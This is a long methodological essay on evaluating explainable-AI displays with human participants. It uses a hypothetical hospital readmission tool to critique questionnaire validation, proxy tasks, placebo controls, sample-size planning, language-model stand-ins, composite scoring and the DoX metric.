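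Alpha is the same in both cases, but a researcher can tell them apart by dividing the average correlation between groups by the average correlation within them. The heterotrait–monotrait ratio works roughly this way. The result is 1 for the general opinion and about 0.2 for the separate qualities. Researchers commonly begin to doubt that the groups measure separate qualities when the ratio exceeds 0.85 or 0.90.

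This problem occurred in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which used six constructs from earlier research to compare ways of explaining why a system had flagged a review as fake. The constructs' alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, all above the usual minimum of 0.70, but the constructs failed the tests of whether they were distinct from one another. An evaluator who checked only the alphas would have wrongly concluded that the questionnaire measured six separate things.

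The second formula is also useful for checking published figures. *Metrics for Explainable AI* reports an alpha of 0.86 for the eight-statement explanation satisfaction scale and an average correlation of 0.71 between statements. With eight statements, that correlation should give an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the two reported figures is probably a mistake.

The XEQ's alpha was 0.956, but with 18 statements, that takes an average correlation between statements of only about 0.55. Asking nearly the same thing twice also raises alpha. Rossberg and colleagues' scale for numerical inputs includes both "I know what this feature measures" and "I know what this feature represents", and few respondents will see much difference between them. The researchers reported McDonald's omega, a statistic similar to alpha that doesn't assume every statement measures the factor equally well, but repetition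 inflates omega too.

Alpha also can't show whether people would give the same answers next month. To find out, Wijekoon and colleagues had 35 students rate the course chatbot again after four weeks. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76. The researchers also report an intraclass correlation of 0.86, almost exactly what one would expect for the average of both ratings. The hospital will probably ask its clinicians only once, so 0.76 is the better guide to how stable their scores would be.

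### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

The evidence so far comes only from people's answers to the questionnaire. Researchers also compare the scores with other measures of the same or a related quality, and check whether the scores differ between systems that are known to differ.

Wijekoon and colleagues gave their respondents no other questionnaire. They explain that no existing scale measured the quality of a whole experience, and that they had taken some of their statements from the closest candidate, the System Causability Scale. The shared wording would have inflated the correlation between the two scales. But they could have compared the learning score with a short test of what people had learned. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether a high learning score means that people learned anything.

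In *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations*, Vilone and Longo (2023) ran a pilot study, revised their statements, and examined the new version with exploratory factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha. They then compared people's answers with a set of quantitative metrics from outside the questionnaire, and they call the result promising. The design is sensible, but agreement with computed metrics is hard to interpret. If the metrics measure how short or simple an explanation is, people's opinions of the explanation could reasonably differ from them.

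To test whether the XEQ separates good experiences from bad ones, Wijekoon and colleagues made a good and a bad version of each experience. The bad versions had less variety in their explanations, didn't match what the user wanted to know or already knew, and did little to encourage interaction. Each respondent saw one version. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the bad ones 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

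The versions were much harder to tell apart from one person's answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which version someone had seen from their 18 answers, and it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also report a standardised difference of 1.76 between the versions, but with a gap that large, a simple rule would sort about 80% of people correctly. A difference of roughly 0.8, which is still large, fits both the 63% and their t-test result much better. The hospital could therefore detect a poor display from the average score of many clinicians, but would learn little from one clinician's score.

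The respondents also watched the experiences on video. They were therefore rating the quality of an interaction that someone else was having.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* describes a much smaller test of this kind, in which eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations on the satisfaction scale. The paper concludes from this test and the earlier expert judgements that the scale "is valid". Eight people are enough to show that a scale has some use, but too few to show that it could distinguish display A from display B.

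(Both of these papers call this test "discriminant validity". Many psychologists use that term for whether two constructs are distinct, which is what the six constructs in the fake-review study failed to show. A buyer who reads that a scale has discriminant validity should find out which of the two the researchers tested.)

### The System Explainability Scale

In *Assessing AI Explainability* (2025), Kibria, Kucirka and Mostafa present the 13-statement System Explainability Scale, which they built on the three qualities of understandability, trust and usability. Twenty clinicians in the United States used the scale to rate a tool that predicts postpartum depression. The tool shows each patient's risk on a coloured gauge and explains it with a SHAP chart much like display A.

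The three dimensions averaged 4.51, 4.53 and 4.71 out of 5, and the overall average was 4.56. Alpha was 0.84. The study's recruitment page, NC TraCS Institute's *Usability Study of an Explainable AI-driven Risk Assessment Tool*, describes the score as quantifying the tool's "overarching Explainability".

Because the scale counts trust as part of explainability, its score can rise without any gain in understanding. The sample of 20 clinicians, about 1.5 per statement, is also too small to reveal the scale's structure. The guidelines that Rossberg and colleagues cite for factor analysis recommend five to 20 people per statement, which for 13 statements means 65 to 260 people, and then as many again to confirm the result. As the 12-statement example shows, an alpha of 0.84 is just as compatible with one general opinion as with three qualities.

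Even the alpha of 0.84 is uncertain. With 20 people and 13 statements, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.93, so the scale's internal consistency could be anything from barely acceptable to excellent. The calculation assumes that answers are spread fairly evenly around their average, which is doubtful when the average is 4.56 on a scale that stops at 5.

With so few people and such high scores, one person's answers can account for most of the alpha. Suppose one clinician answers 3 to all 13 statements, while each of the other 19 chooses randomly between 4 and 5, picking 5 slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The average would be 4.56 and alpha would typically be about 0.89, even though 19 of the 20 clinicians had no consistent opinion. These answers are invented, and there is no reason to think that Kibria and colleagues' clinicians answered this way.

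Because the scores were near the top of the scale, the tool's average could rise by at most 0.44 points, even if the developers made it much easier to understand. The scores may be high partly because the clinicians were unpaid volunteers with an interest in the tool, and they used it on a recorded video call with the research team. Such recruitment is common. The review *Scale development* found that homogeneous or convenience samples were the limitation scale developers reported most often, in 64% of cases.

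The lack of a comparison matters more. The clinicians rated only one tool, so nobody knows how they would have scored a bad one. If they had given 4.4 to a version without the SHAP chart, 4.56 would be unremarkable. Kibria and colleagues could have tested this by hiding the chart from half the clinicians.

They also report a correlation of 0.81 with explainability. This is external evidence for the scale only if they measured explainability with something other than the scale. Part of a scale is bound to correlate highly with the total, and even three unrelated scores with equal variance each correlate at 0.58 with their sum. If the comparison was with an overall rating by the same clinicians, it shows that those who rated the tool well on specific points also rated it well overall. With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.92.

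### What the clinicians said about the tool

The researchers also collected comments from the same 20 clinicians, which they analyse in *Usability Testing of an Explainable AI-enhanced Tool for Clinical Decision Support* (2025). The clinicians answered written questions before they saw the tool and then thought aloud while using it. Two of the researchers independently sorted the 68 comments from the sessions into themes. They agreed on 78%, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

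kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters, who had both worked on the project, would have agreed on about 29% of the comments by chance. A kappa of 0.69 is respectable, but it shows only that they sorted the comments similarly.

Three of the themes were understandability, trust and usability. The scale doesn't cover the fourth, usefulness. Only eight of the 68 comments were about usefulness, but they included the most pointed. "But what do I do with that information?" one clinician asked about a high-risk result. Others wanted automatic referrals, material for patients, or a tool that drew its data from the medical record. Kibria and colleagues define usefulness as the ability to generate personalised recommendations that people can act on. A tool could therefore score 4.56 on their scale without helping anyone decide what to do next. This may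 not be a gap in the tool's explainability, since a clinician who asks for a recommendation may understand the prediction and want a tool that does more.

Trust came up in 21 of 41 comments before the clinicians used the tool and in 13 of 68 while they were using it. Kibria and colleagues take this as a sign that using the tool eased people's doubts. It may have, but the questions also differed. Beforehand, clinicians said what developers of such a tool should prioritise, a topic likely to prompt remarks about accuracy, bias and privacy. While using the tool, they talked about the screen in front of them, and 30 of the 68 comments were about usability.

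The comments also cast doubt on the high scores. Kibria and colleagues write that clinicians struggled with the "beeswarm" plot, which shows how each input affects predictions across all patients, and that they need substantial training in such methods. One clinician worried that the boundaries between the green, orange and red zones might be arbitrary, and that junior colleagues would treat a middling score as safe. Yet none of the three dimensions averaged below 4.5, perhaps because the clinicians were rating the simpler chart for individual patients, which they liked. A developer who saw only the scores would not have known that anything needed fixing.

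There is still a good case for a short scale. Kibria and colleagues note that the field has no standard definition of explainability, and that developers need to hear from clinicians before they finish a tool. Clinicians have little time, but they can respond to 13 statements in a few minutes. The researchers defend their sample size by citing usability research that found about 20 people were enough to reveal most of an interface's problems. The study worked well for that purpose, revealing the confusing plot, missing links between screens and the demand for next steps. The System Usability Scale also had no published validation at first.

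The hospital could reasonably use a scale like this to compare successive drafts of display A, as long as it didn't present the score as proof that the tool is explainable. The clinicians in Kibria and colleagues' study also had to interpret the tool's predictions aloud during the session. If the hospital asks clinicians to do the same and marks their interpretations right or wrong, it will have a test of understanding as well as the ratings, with little extra work.

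## Designing the study

Researchers seldom test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all 18,254 papers, had tested their method on people.

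The true share is probably higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and "human" or "user" had to come just before a word like "test", "trial" or "interview". "Study" and "participants" weren't among the search terms, so the search could miss an abstract mentioning "a user study with 200 participants". It also left out workshop papers and papers in languages other than English. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found 82 user studies in healthcare alone. Nauta and colleagues read 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included a test of the method with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

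Some of the 128 tests were also weak, because participants only answered yes or no when asked whether they found a method explainable, or compared it with an alternative full of grammatical errors. The hospital therefore can't assume that anyone has properly tested the methods behind displays A and B, and will probably have to run its own study.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. At the hospital, clinicians would plan discharges with display A or display B. Success is strong evidence because the study tests the display on the task it is meant to support, but this kind of study takes a lot of experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim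 suggest including explanations written by people for comparison. For example, a senior colleague's note on each patient would show how much a good explanation could help.

In human-grounded evaluation, such as a prediction test, people do a simpler task that keeps the essential part of the real one. Lay people can often take part, so the study is cheaper and can be larger. This approach suits general questions, such as which chart format people read best under time pressure.

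Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. Instead, a computer calculates a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation, such as the number of bars in a chart. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this when earlier studies with people have validated the type of explanation, when a method isn't ready for users, or when an experiment would be unethical. Computed scores are well suited to measuring fidelity, because it depends only on the explanation and the model. A computed score for understandability is a guess about how well people will understand the explanation, so researchers have to check it in a study with people at least once.

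The simpler levels of evaluation help in choosing a display only if their results carry over to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as an open problem, and the results of a later experiment were discouraging.

### When a proxy task misleads

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a real task with a proxy task, an artificial one that researchers use in its place. The real task was to decide from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. In the proxy task, 183 online workers predicted what a simulated AI would decide. Another 102 did the real task, 65 with the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 with the recommendation alone, and 18 without AI. Everyone saw 24 photographs, and the AI was wrong on six.

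Participants who received explanations saw a different type in each half of the session. One type showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

| Result | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
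| Real task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions after right advice | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions after wrong advice | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. A developer who relied on accuracy in the proxy task would have concluded that the two types of explanation were equally good. A developer who ran the real task but looked only at the ratings would have chosen the list of ingredients, even though people accepted more wrong advice when they used it.

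Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. Predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A follow-up gives this some support. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have ignored.

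The differences in trust were small, at most a quarter of a point, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. A prediction test is still the right way for the hospital to measure tested understanding, but it can't replace watching clinicians make decisions. The hospital should run think-aloud sessions, which are good for finding faults in a display, separately from the sessions in which it measures reliance.

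### Who takes part, and who sees which display

Whether online workers can stand in for real users depends on what the users need to know. Stumpf and colleagues outline a study of an AI system that screens job applicants, in which online workers would play applicants. They doubt that online workers could play hiring managers as well. For a study of who should get the last bed in intensive care, they would recruit nurses, because nobody without medical knowledge could interpret the explanations. The healthcare review excluded 18 studies because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. The hospital could use online workers to find out whether lay people understand the sentences in display B, but not how clinicians would use those sentences.

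Experts also differ in how they approach a study. The healthcare review describes a study in which six residents, working without AI, were right in 83% of cases and ten specialists in 76%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but the residents also spent about 15% longer on the task, perhaps because they saw it as an opportunity to test their skills. The review recommends reporting results separately for each level of experience.

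Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees one display or several. In a within-subjects design, every clinician uses both displays. This takes fewer people because the researchers compare each clinician with herself. She can also say which display she prefers. In a between-subjects design, each clinician uses only one display.

For the readmission tool, the main drawback of a within-subjects design is learning. A clinician who has studied display A will still know which inputs matter to the model when she moves on to display B or to no explanation. Having half the clinicians start with each display spreads this advantage evenly but doesn't remove it. Stumpf and colleagues chose between-subjects designs for both the hiring and intensive-care studies. The hospital could do the same for its prediction test, then show everyone the other display at the end to find out which they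 prefer.

### No explanation or an empty one

Most studies compare people who see an explanation with people who see none, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). That comparison measures the total effect of adding an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the content caused the effect. People sometimes respond to the mere form of a reason, as the photocopier experiment showed.

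A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no information about the output. For display B, it could be a text of the same length with the statement that the tool calculates every rating from the patient's record, using a model trained on past patients. If clinicians trust the tool as much with this text as with display B, their trust doesn't come from the information about the patient in display B.

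*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) uses "placebo study" to mean a study that compares a sham with a baseline, and "placebo-controlled study" to mean one that compares a sham with a working system. The hospital can make both comparisons by showing one group of clinicians no explanation, a second group the placebo and a third group display B.

The 2018 survey also suggests randomly generated explanations as a baseline. This would be a poor choice for display A, because a chart with random bars gives clinicians false information and could lead them to worse decisions. Display A would then look good just because it did no harm. A plain list of the inputs, without bars, would be a fairer placebo.

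In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with help from an AI system. Those given informative explanations scored higher than those given placebo explanations, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the explanations. A study that used only a satisfaction questionnaire would have missed the benefit. The placebos were also not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the questionnaire may have been too insensitive to separate any of the groups.

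*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that few researchers in the field use placebos, and summarises some studies that did. In one, people agreed with a classifier much more often when given a placebo explanation than when given none. In another, placebo explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. The hospital should therefore present the placebo and display B as coming from the same source.

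### Cases in which the system is wrong

The study has to include patients for whom the tool was wrong, or a clinician who accepts every rating without checking it will get a perfect score. In the food experiment, the two types of explanation led to clearly different decisions only when the advice was wrong.

Stumpf and colleagues describe a design for a study in which experts correct a model's classifications of tumour images. They recommend using 20 images with three mistakes, because more mistakes could quickly destroy people's trust and affect the other measurements. They would also tell participants in advance that the system is well trained but can be wrong. They leave open whether to give its real accuracy or a set figure such as 95%. The real figure seems better, because a false one would distort the trust the study is meant to measure.

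Three mistakes are enough to compare large groups but reveal little about any one person. A clinician's rate of overruling wrong advice can only come out as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In the hospital's invented reliance figures, clinicians who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice 65% of the time with display A and 35% with display B. Suppose a clinician has a true rate of 65% and is right at first in all three cases. Her chance of overruling the tool only once or not at all is:

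3 × 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35³ = 0.28

So more than a quarter of the time, she would look like a typical user of display B. To estimate her rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to show her about 87 mistakes. With three mistakes in every 20 patients, that means nearly 600 patients. It would take even more because cases she got wrong from the start don't count towards this rate.

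Thirty clinicians per display would provide up to 90 such cases for each group, enough to detect a gap as large as 65% versus 35%. To also identify individuals who follow the tool too readily, the hospital needs a higher share of errors, which risks making everyone suspicious. In their intensive-care design, Stumpf and colleagues use an AI that is right 80% of the time, and they report results separately for right and wrong advice. The order of the errors also matters, because an early mistake may put people off the tool for the rest of the session. Buçinca and colleagues placed the errors at the same positions for everyone, three in each half.

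### How many clinicians

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. In the hospital's hypothetical prediction test, clinicians correctly predicted 60% of the tool's ratings with no explanation, 72% with display A and 62% with display B.

Suppose each clinician uses one display and predicts 20 ratings. Assume that clinicians' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Luck in answering only 20 questions adds a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the two combine to give about 15. The usual approximation is then:

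clinicians per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Difference | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| Display A and no explanation | 12 points | 25 |
| Display A and display B | 10 points | 36 |
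| Display B and no explanation | 2 points | about 880 |

Display B's gain is one-sixth of display A's, so detecting it takes about 36 times as many people. No ordinary hospital could recruit 1,760 clinicians, and a gain of two points is probably too small to matter anyway. It makes more sense to decide on the smallest worthwhile gain beforehand and calculate the sample size needed to detect it. With 36 clinicians per group, an observed gain of 2 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 9. The hospital could rule out a gain as large as 12 points, but it couldn't conclude that display B has no effect.

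A common mistake is to count answers instead of people. Twelve clinicians who each predict 20 ratings give 240 answers. Answers from 240 different people would be about enough to detect display A's gain. But because these come from only 12 people, some of whom are better at the task than others, the study has only about an even chance of detecting it.

Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy on the real task from 68% to 74%, but their statistical test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people received a recommendation without an explanation. Their result for wrong advice is sounder because it compares how each person performed with each of the two types of explanation.

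A within-subjects comparison of displays A and B would need only about 20 clinicians in total instead of 72, if clinicians who are good with one display are equally good with the other. Each clinician would have to predict 20 ratings per display, and learning would still be a problem.

Many real studies are smaller than any of these. The 82 studies in the healthcare review averaged 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Under the assumptions above, a study with 16 clinicians in two equal groups could reliably detect only a gain of more than about 20 points. The review advises researchers who can't recruit enough people to interview a few in depth instead. That seems right, since a few clinicians can point out a confusing axis label, even though they are too few to show that one display is ten points better than another.

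### The same question in different words

The healthcare review found that most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and that almost none reused questions from an earlier study. The review lists the wordings, which differ a lot. Pooling small studies would help if they used the same questions.

| Statement | What agreement may mean |
|---|---|
| "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret" | The person can read the chart |
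| "I understand what the system is thinking" | The person feels they understand the model |
| "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | The person feels able to predict the model |
| "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results" | The person trusts the system, likes the explanations, or both |

The first three statements count as measures of understanding, but a clinician could easily agree with the first and disagree with the third. The fourth combines a rating of trust with a reason for it. A clinician who trusts the tool because it has been right for years and never opens the explanation has no good way to answer the fourth.

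The studies in the review measured understanding more often than any other quality. Of the 82 studies, 33 measured it, and 17 of those relied only on what people said about their own understanding. Two studies that both report an understanding score of 4.2 out of 5 may therefore have measured different things. The hospital should reuse existing questions where it can and print the exact wording of every question it asks.

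### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting clinicians is slow, and some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human readers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this for explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote short texts explaining 60 forecasts, then acted as non-expert readers in five tasks and produced 2,730 judgements.

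In one task, the language models estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The texts didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they raised the language models' confidence. A placebo test showed that this increase came from the presence of a text, not its content. When the inputs were unlike the forecasting model's training data, the texts seemed to make the language models worse at recognising unreliable forecasts.

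Some of this resembles what people do, since Hong and Roth's participants also gained confidence but hardly any accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Bona and colleagues, in which model judges agreed with people about the broad qualities of explanations but were weaker at checking numbers. That weakness would matter for display A, which is mostly numbers.

Lukassen and colleagues tested no people, though, so nobody knows whether humans would have done the same on their tasks. Attention may be one reason explanations helped language models far more than people in Hong and Roth's study. A language model processes the whole explanation every time, while a busy clinician may skip it, and the food experiment suggests that such differences in attention can change which explanation works best.

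The large number of judgements is also misleading, because they come from two models and give little idea of how much human readers would differ. The hospital could reasonably use a language model to rehearse the study and find ambiguous questions before the first clinician arrives, but it shouldn't count the model's answers as results.

### What to disclose

Of the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't give the number of participants. Many left out their expertise or their relationship to the researchers, who may have recruited people with a reason to praise the method. A report on the hospital's study should state:

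- how many people took part, how the hospital recruited and paid them, what experience they had, and whether any had worked on the tool
- how many people the researchers excluded, and why (Buçinca and colleagues dropped 28 of 313 for failing common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is)
- exactly what each group saw, including the version of the model, the explanation method and any placebo
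- what participants had to do, and whether it was the real task or a proxy
- how the researchers chose the patient cases, how many the tool got wrong, where those came in the order, and what participants had heard about its accuracy
- the full wording of every question, with the answer scale and the scoring rules
- the main outcome and the sample-size calculation, both fixed before the study began
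- results for right and wrong advice separately, and for each level of experience, with confidence intervals
- how the analysis dealt with repeated answers from the same person
- every measure the researchers collected, including those that showed no difference
- any use of language models in place of people, with the model, the instructions and the evidence that its answers match those of the intended users

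## Whether the results can become one score

By the end of its study, the hospital has ratings, test scores, reliance rates and a usability score for each display. The committee choosing a display would probably prefer a single number. Adding the results together gives a meaningful total only if arithmetic makes sense for each measure and there is a good reason to combine them.

### Averaging agreement ratings

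In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much information their numbers carry. The numbers on a nominal scale are only labels, like those on hospital wards. An ordinal scale gives an order but not the size of the gaps, like places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a clinician who spends 40 seconds on a display spends twice as long as one who spends 20.

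Answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are ordinal. Averaging them treats them as interval data, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Suppose four clinicians each give a chart a 4 for understanding, while four others give a text 2, 2, 6 and 7. The text has the higher average, 4.25 against 4. But if clinicians barely distinguish between the top answers, a 6 might really represent 5.3 and a 7 might represent 5.5. The same answers would then give the text an average of 3.7, below the chart's. The ranking therefore depends on the spacing between answers, which the ratings alone can't show.

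Still, such averages are often good enough. The reversal happened only because clinicians disagreed about the text. For a seven-point scale, the hospital can compare the share of clinicians who gave each display at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on up to 7. If display B's share is at least as large every time, its average will be at least as high as display A's however the answers are spaced, as long as they stay in order. A System Usability Scale (SUS) score of 66 is also informative, mainly because it can be compared with the average product's score of 68, whether or not the steps between answers are equal.

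Averages are much less suitable for showing how far apart two displays are. In another invented example, clinicians rated their understanding 4.6 with display A and 5.8 with display B, so a vendor might claim that B's score is 26% higher. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the same ratings become 60 and 80, and B's advantage grows to 33% only because the conversion moves the zero point.

### One quality or an index

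*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to computing. Its first example is a person's height. Each ruler reading is the true height plus some error, and if the errors are random, averaging more readings brings the result closer to the true height. The readings agree because they all measure the same height, so losing one has little effect on the estimate.

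Socioeconomic status, another of their examples, is different because leaving out a component changes what the total measures. Its components include income, wealth, education and occupation. Someone who loses their job drops in income but keeps their degree. Jacobs and Wallach mention an artist with a low income and considerable wealth, whose status will look too low to a researcher who measures only income.

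Methodologists call indicators "reflective" if one underlying quality produces them, as height produces the readings on a tape measure, and "formative" if they merely make up an index. With reflective indicators, researchers can estimate from data how closely each one follows the quality, and modest changes to the weights rarely matter much. Data can't settle the weights in an index. If an index combines education and income, for example, the person who builds it has to decide how much a year of education should count compared with a year's income.

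So only reflective indicators justify talking about "the" explainability score. An index has as many possible scores as there are defensible sets of weights.

Understanding, trust and usability look like parts of an index. If one quality produced all three, they should mostly rise and fall together, but better understanding can lower trust, and a simpler display can be easier to use while teaching people less. The overall score of the System Explainability Scale is therefore better read as an index, despite its high alpha.

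Clinicians' ratings of understandability, trust and usability may rise and fall together if they all reflect a general opinion of the display. One score would then be justified, but only as a measure of that opinion.

Jacobs and Wallach also discuss a dispute over the fairness of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that defendants rated as high risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Researchers later showed that a tool like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, so the dispute was about values even though it looked mathematical. Disputes over the weights in an explainability score are often similar. If a manager wants usability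 to count double and an auditor wants to leave it out, they disagree about what the explanation is for.

### Combining the hospital's results

To combine the results in this invented example, the hospital first converts its 1-to-7 ratings to a 0-to-100 scale by subtracting 1, dividing by 6 and multiplying by 100. The other results already use that scale.

| Result (invented figures) | Display A | Display B |
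|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | 60 | 80 |
| Trust rating | 58.3 | 78.3 |
| Usability (SUS) | 66 | 81 |
| Correct predictions | 72 | 62 |
| Mean of the two reliance rates | 67.5 | 60 |

Four reasonable-looking rules then give different winners.

| Rule | Display A | Display B | Better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two ratings and usability | 61.4 | 79.8 | B |
| Replace the ratings with predictions and reliance | 68.5 | 67.7 | A |
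| Do the same, but count usability twice | 67.9 | 71.0 | B |
| Require people to resist wrong advice at least half the time | 65%, passes | 35%, fails | A |

The first rule assumes that clinicians know how well they understand the tool, and that more trust is always better. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar shortcut in American healthcare, where models selected patients for extra care using predicted costs instead of medical need. Costs were easy to measure and plausibly related to need, but people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access. In a study they cite, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Self-rated understanding is similarly convenient, but it gives display B a 20-point lead that the prediction test doesn't support.

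The second rule uses what clinicians did, but display A's lead of 0.8 points is too small to distinguish from chance. With 36 clinicians per display, the difference between the totals has a margin of error of about 2.3 points from chance variation in the prediction scores alone.

The second rule also assumes that zero is in the right place on each scale. Clinicians with no explanation already predicted 60% of the ratings correctly, so most of display A's score of 72 doesn't come from the display. The reliance score has a starting point of 50. People who always follow the tool adopt all its right advice and resist none of its wrong advice, so their mean is 50. People who always ignore it, or decide by tossing a coin, also get 50. If the hospital resets both scales so that these starting points count as 0 and a perfect result as 100, display A gets 30 for predictions and 35 for reliance, and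 display B gets 5 and 20. The totals become 43.7 and 35.3, which makes display A's lead ten times as large with the same data and nominal weights.

Giving the reliance rates equal weight in the mean is also an assumption, appropriate if the tool is right in half of its disagreements with clinicians. If it is right in 80% of them, clinicians end up with the correct answer in 69% of disagreements with display A and 75% with display B. Using these figures instead of the simple means gives totals of 69.0 and 72.7, so display B again scores higher. This weighting at least has a factual basis, since the hospital can count how often the tool is right.

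It's harder to find such a basis for usability's weight. Display B overtakes display A once usability counts about 17% more than each of the other two results, and a committee probably couldn't defend its weights that precisely.

Under the first three rules, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Display B's 85% for adopting right advice offsets its 35% for resisting wrong advice, and its pleasant text offsets both its prediction score and its reliance figure. The fourth rule sets a minimum for resisting wrong advice, on the assumption that nothing else can make up for falling below it. The minimum is a choice, and half is low, because people tossing a coin would reach it. Clinicians who ignored the tool completely would score 100%, so the hospital also needs a minimum for adopting right advice.

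### The Degree of Explainability

A computer could calculate a score without clinicians. Francesco Sovrano and Fabio Vitali propose one called the Degree of Explainability, or DoX, which measures how well a text answers basic questions. They base it on the work of the philosopher Peter Achinstein, for whom explaining is answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. The calculation has five steps:

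1. Someone lists the aspects that need explaining. For a tool that predicts heart disease, Sovrano and Vitali listed five, including the patient's risk and the most important factors.
2. Software splits the text into details, each roughly a clause long, and discards near-duplicates.
3. The software combines every aspect with 25 types of question. Eight are single words, such as "why", "how" and "who", and 17 are longer, such as "in what case" and "what is the result".
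4. A language model scores how relevant each detail is to each question, from 0 to 1. The software ignores scores below a threshold, such as 0.15, and adds up the others.
5. The software averages these sums over all the aspects to get one number per type of question, then averages those numbers.

Suppose a text contains three details about recent admissions, and their relevance to "why recent admissions?" is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 (invented figures). The software drops the 0.1 and adds the other two scores, giving 1.0. A text can therefore gain points by adding relevant details, and there is no maximum score. Sovrano and Vitali defend adding the scores because a mean would ignore how much information a text contains, so a short leaflet could score as high as a long manual.

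*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* tested the score on the heart-disease tool and a loan-approval system. The first test compared each system with a version that showed only the prediction and some context. With explanations, the average score rose from 0.53 to 1.49 for the heart tool and from 0.46 to 1.52 for the loan system. That increase is reassuring, but adding explanations would probably have raised a simple word count too.

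The second test used results from two studies in which 192 people took multiple-choice quizzes. Some saw only the standard explanation, while others could also consult at least 50 web pages of background material. The extra pages raised the explainability score from 0.21 to 21.59 for the heart tool and from 1.19 to 18.75 for the loan system. People with the extra pages also did better in the quizzes. But the comparison covered only questions whose answers weren't in the standard explanation, which were 15 of the 18 questions about the heart tool, so people who had access to the answers were almost bound to do better. The test shows that more relevant content helps, but it doesn't establish that a score of 20 means more understanding than a score of 15.

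Many of the quiz questions were about general medicine rather than the model, such as "What is LDL?" and "What are the causes of angina?" A vendor could raise a score based on such topics by attaching a medical encyclopedia. The hospital could prevent this by listing only aspects of the readmission model, such as its inputs and known errors.

Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that the calculation assumes the text is true, so display B could score well while misdescribing the model. They also acknowledge that the score ignores presentation. In the heart study, one group got the extra material as a document of more than 50 pages and another could search it interactively, yet both versions had the same score. They therefore recommend combining DoX with a check of correctness and using it as a cheap aid during development that doesn't fully replace user studies.

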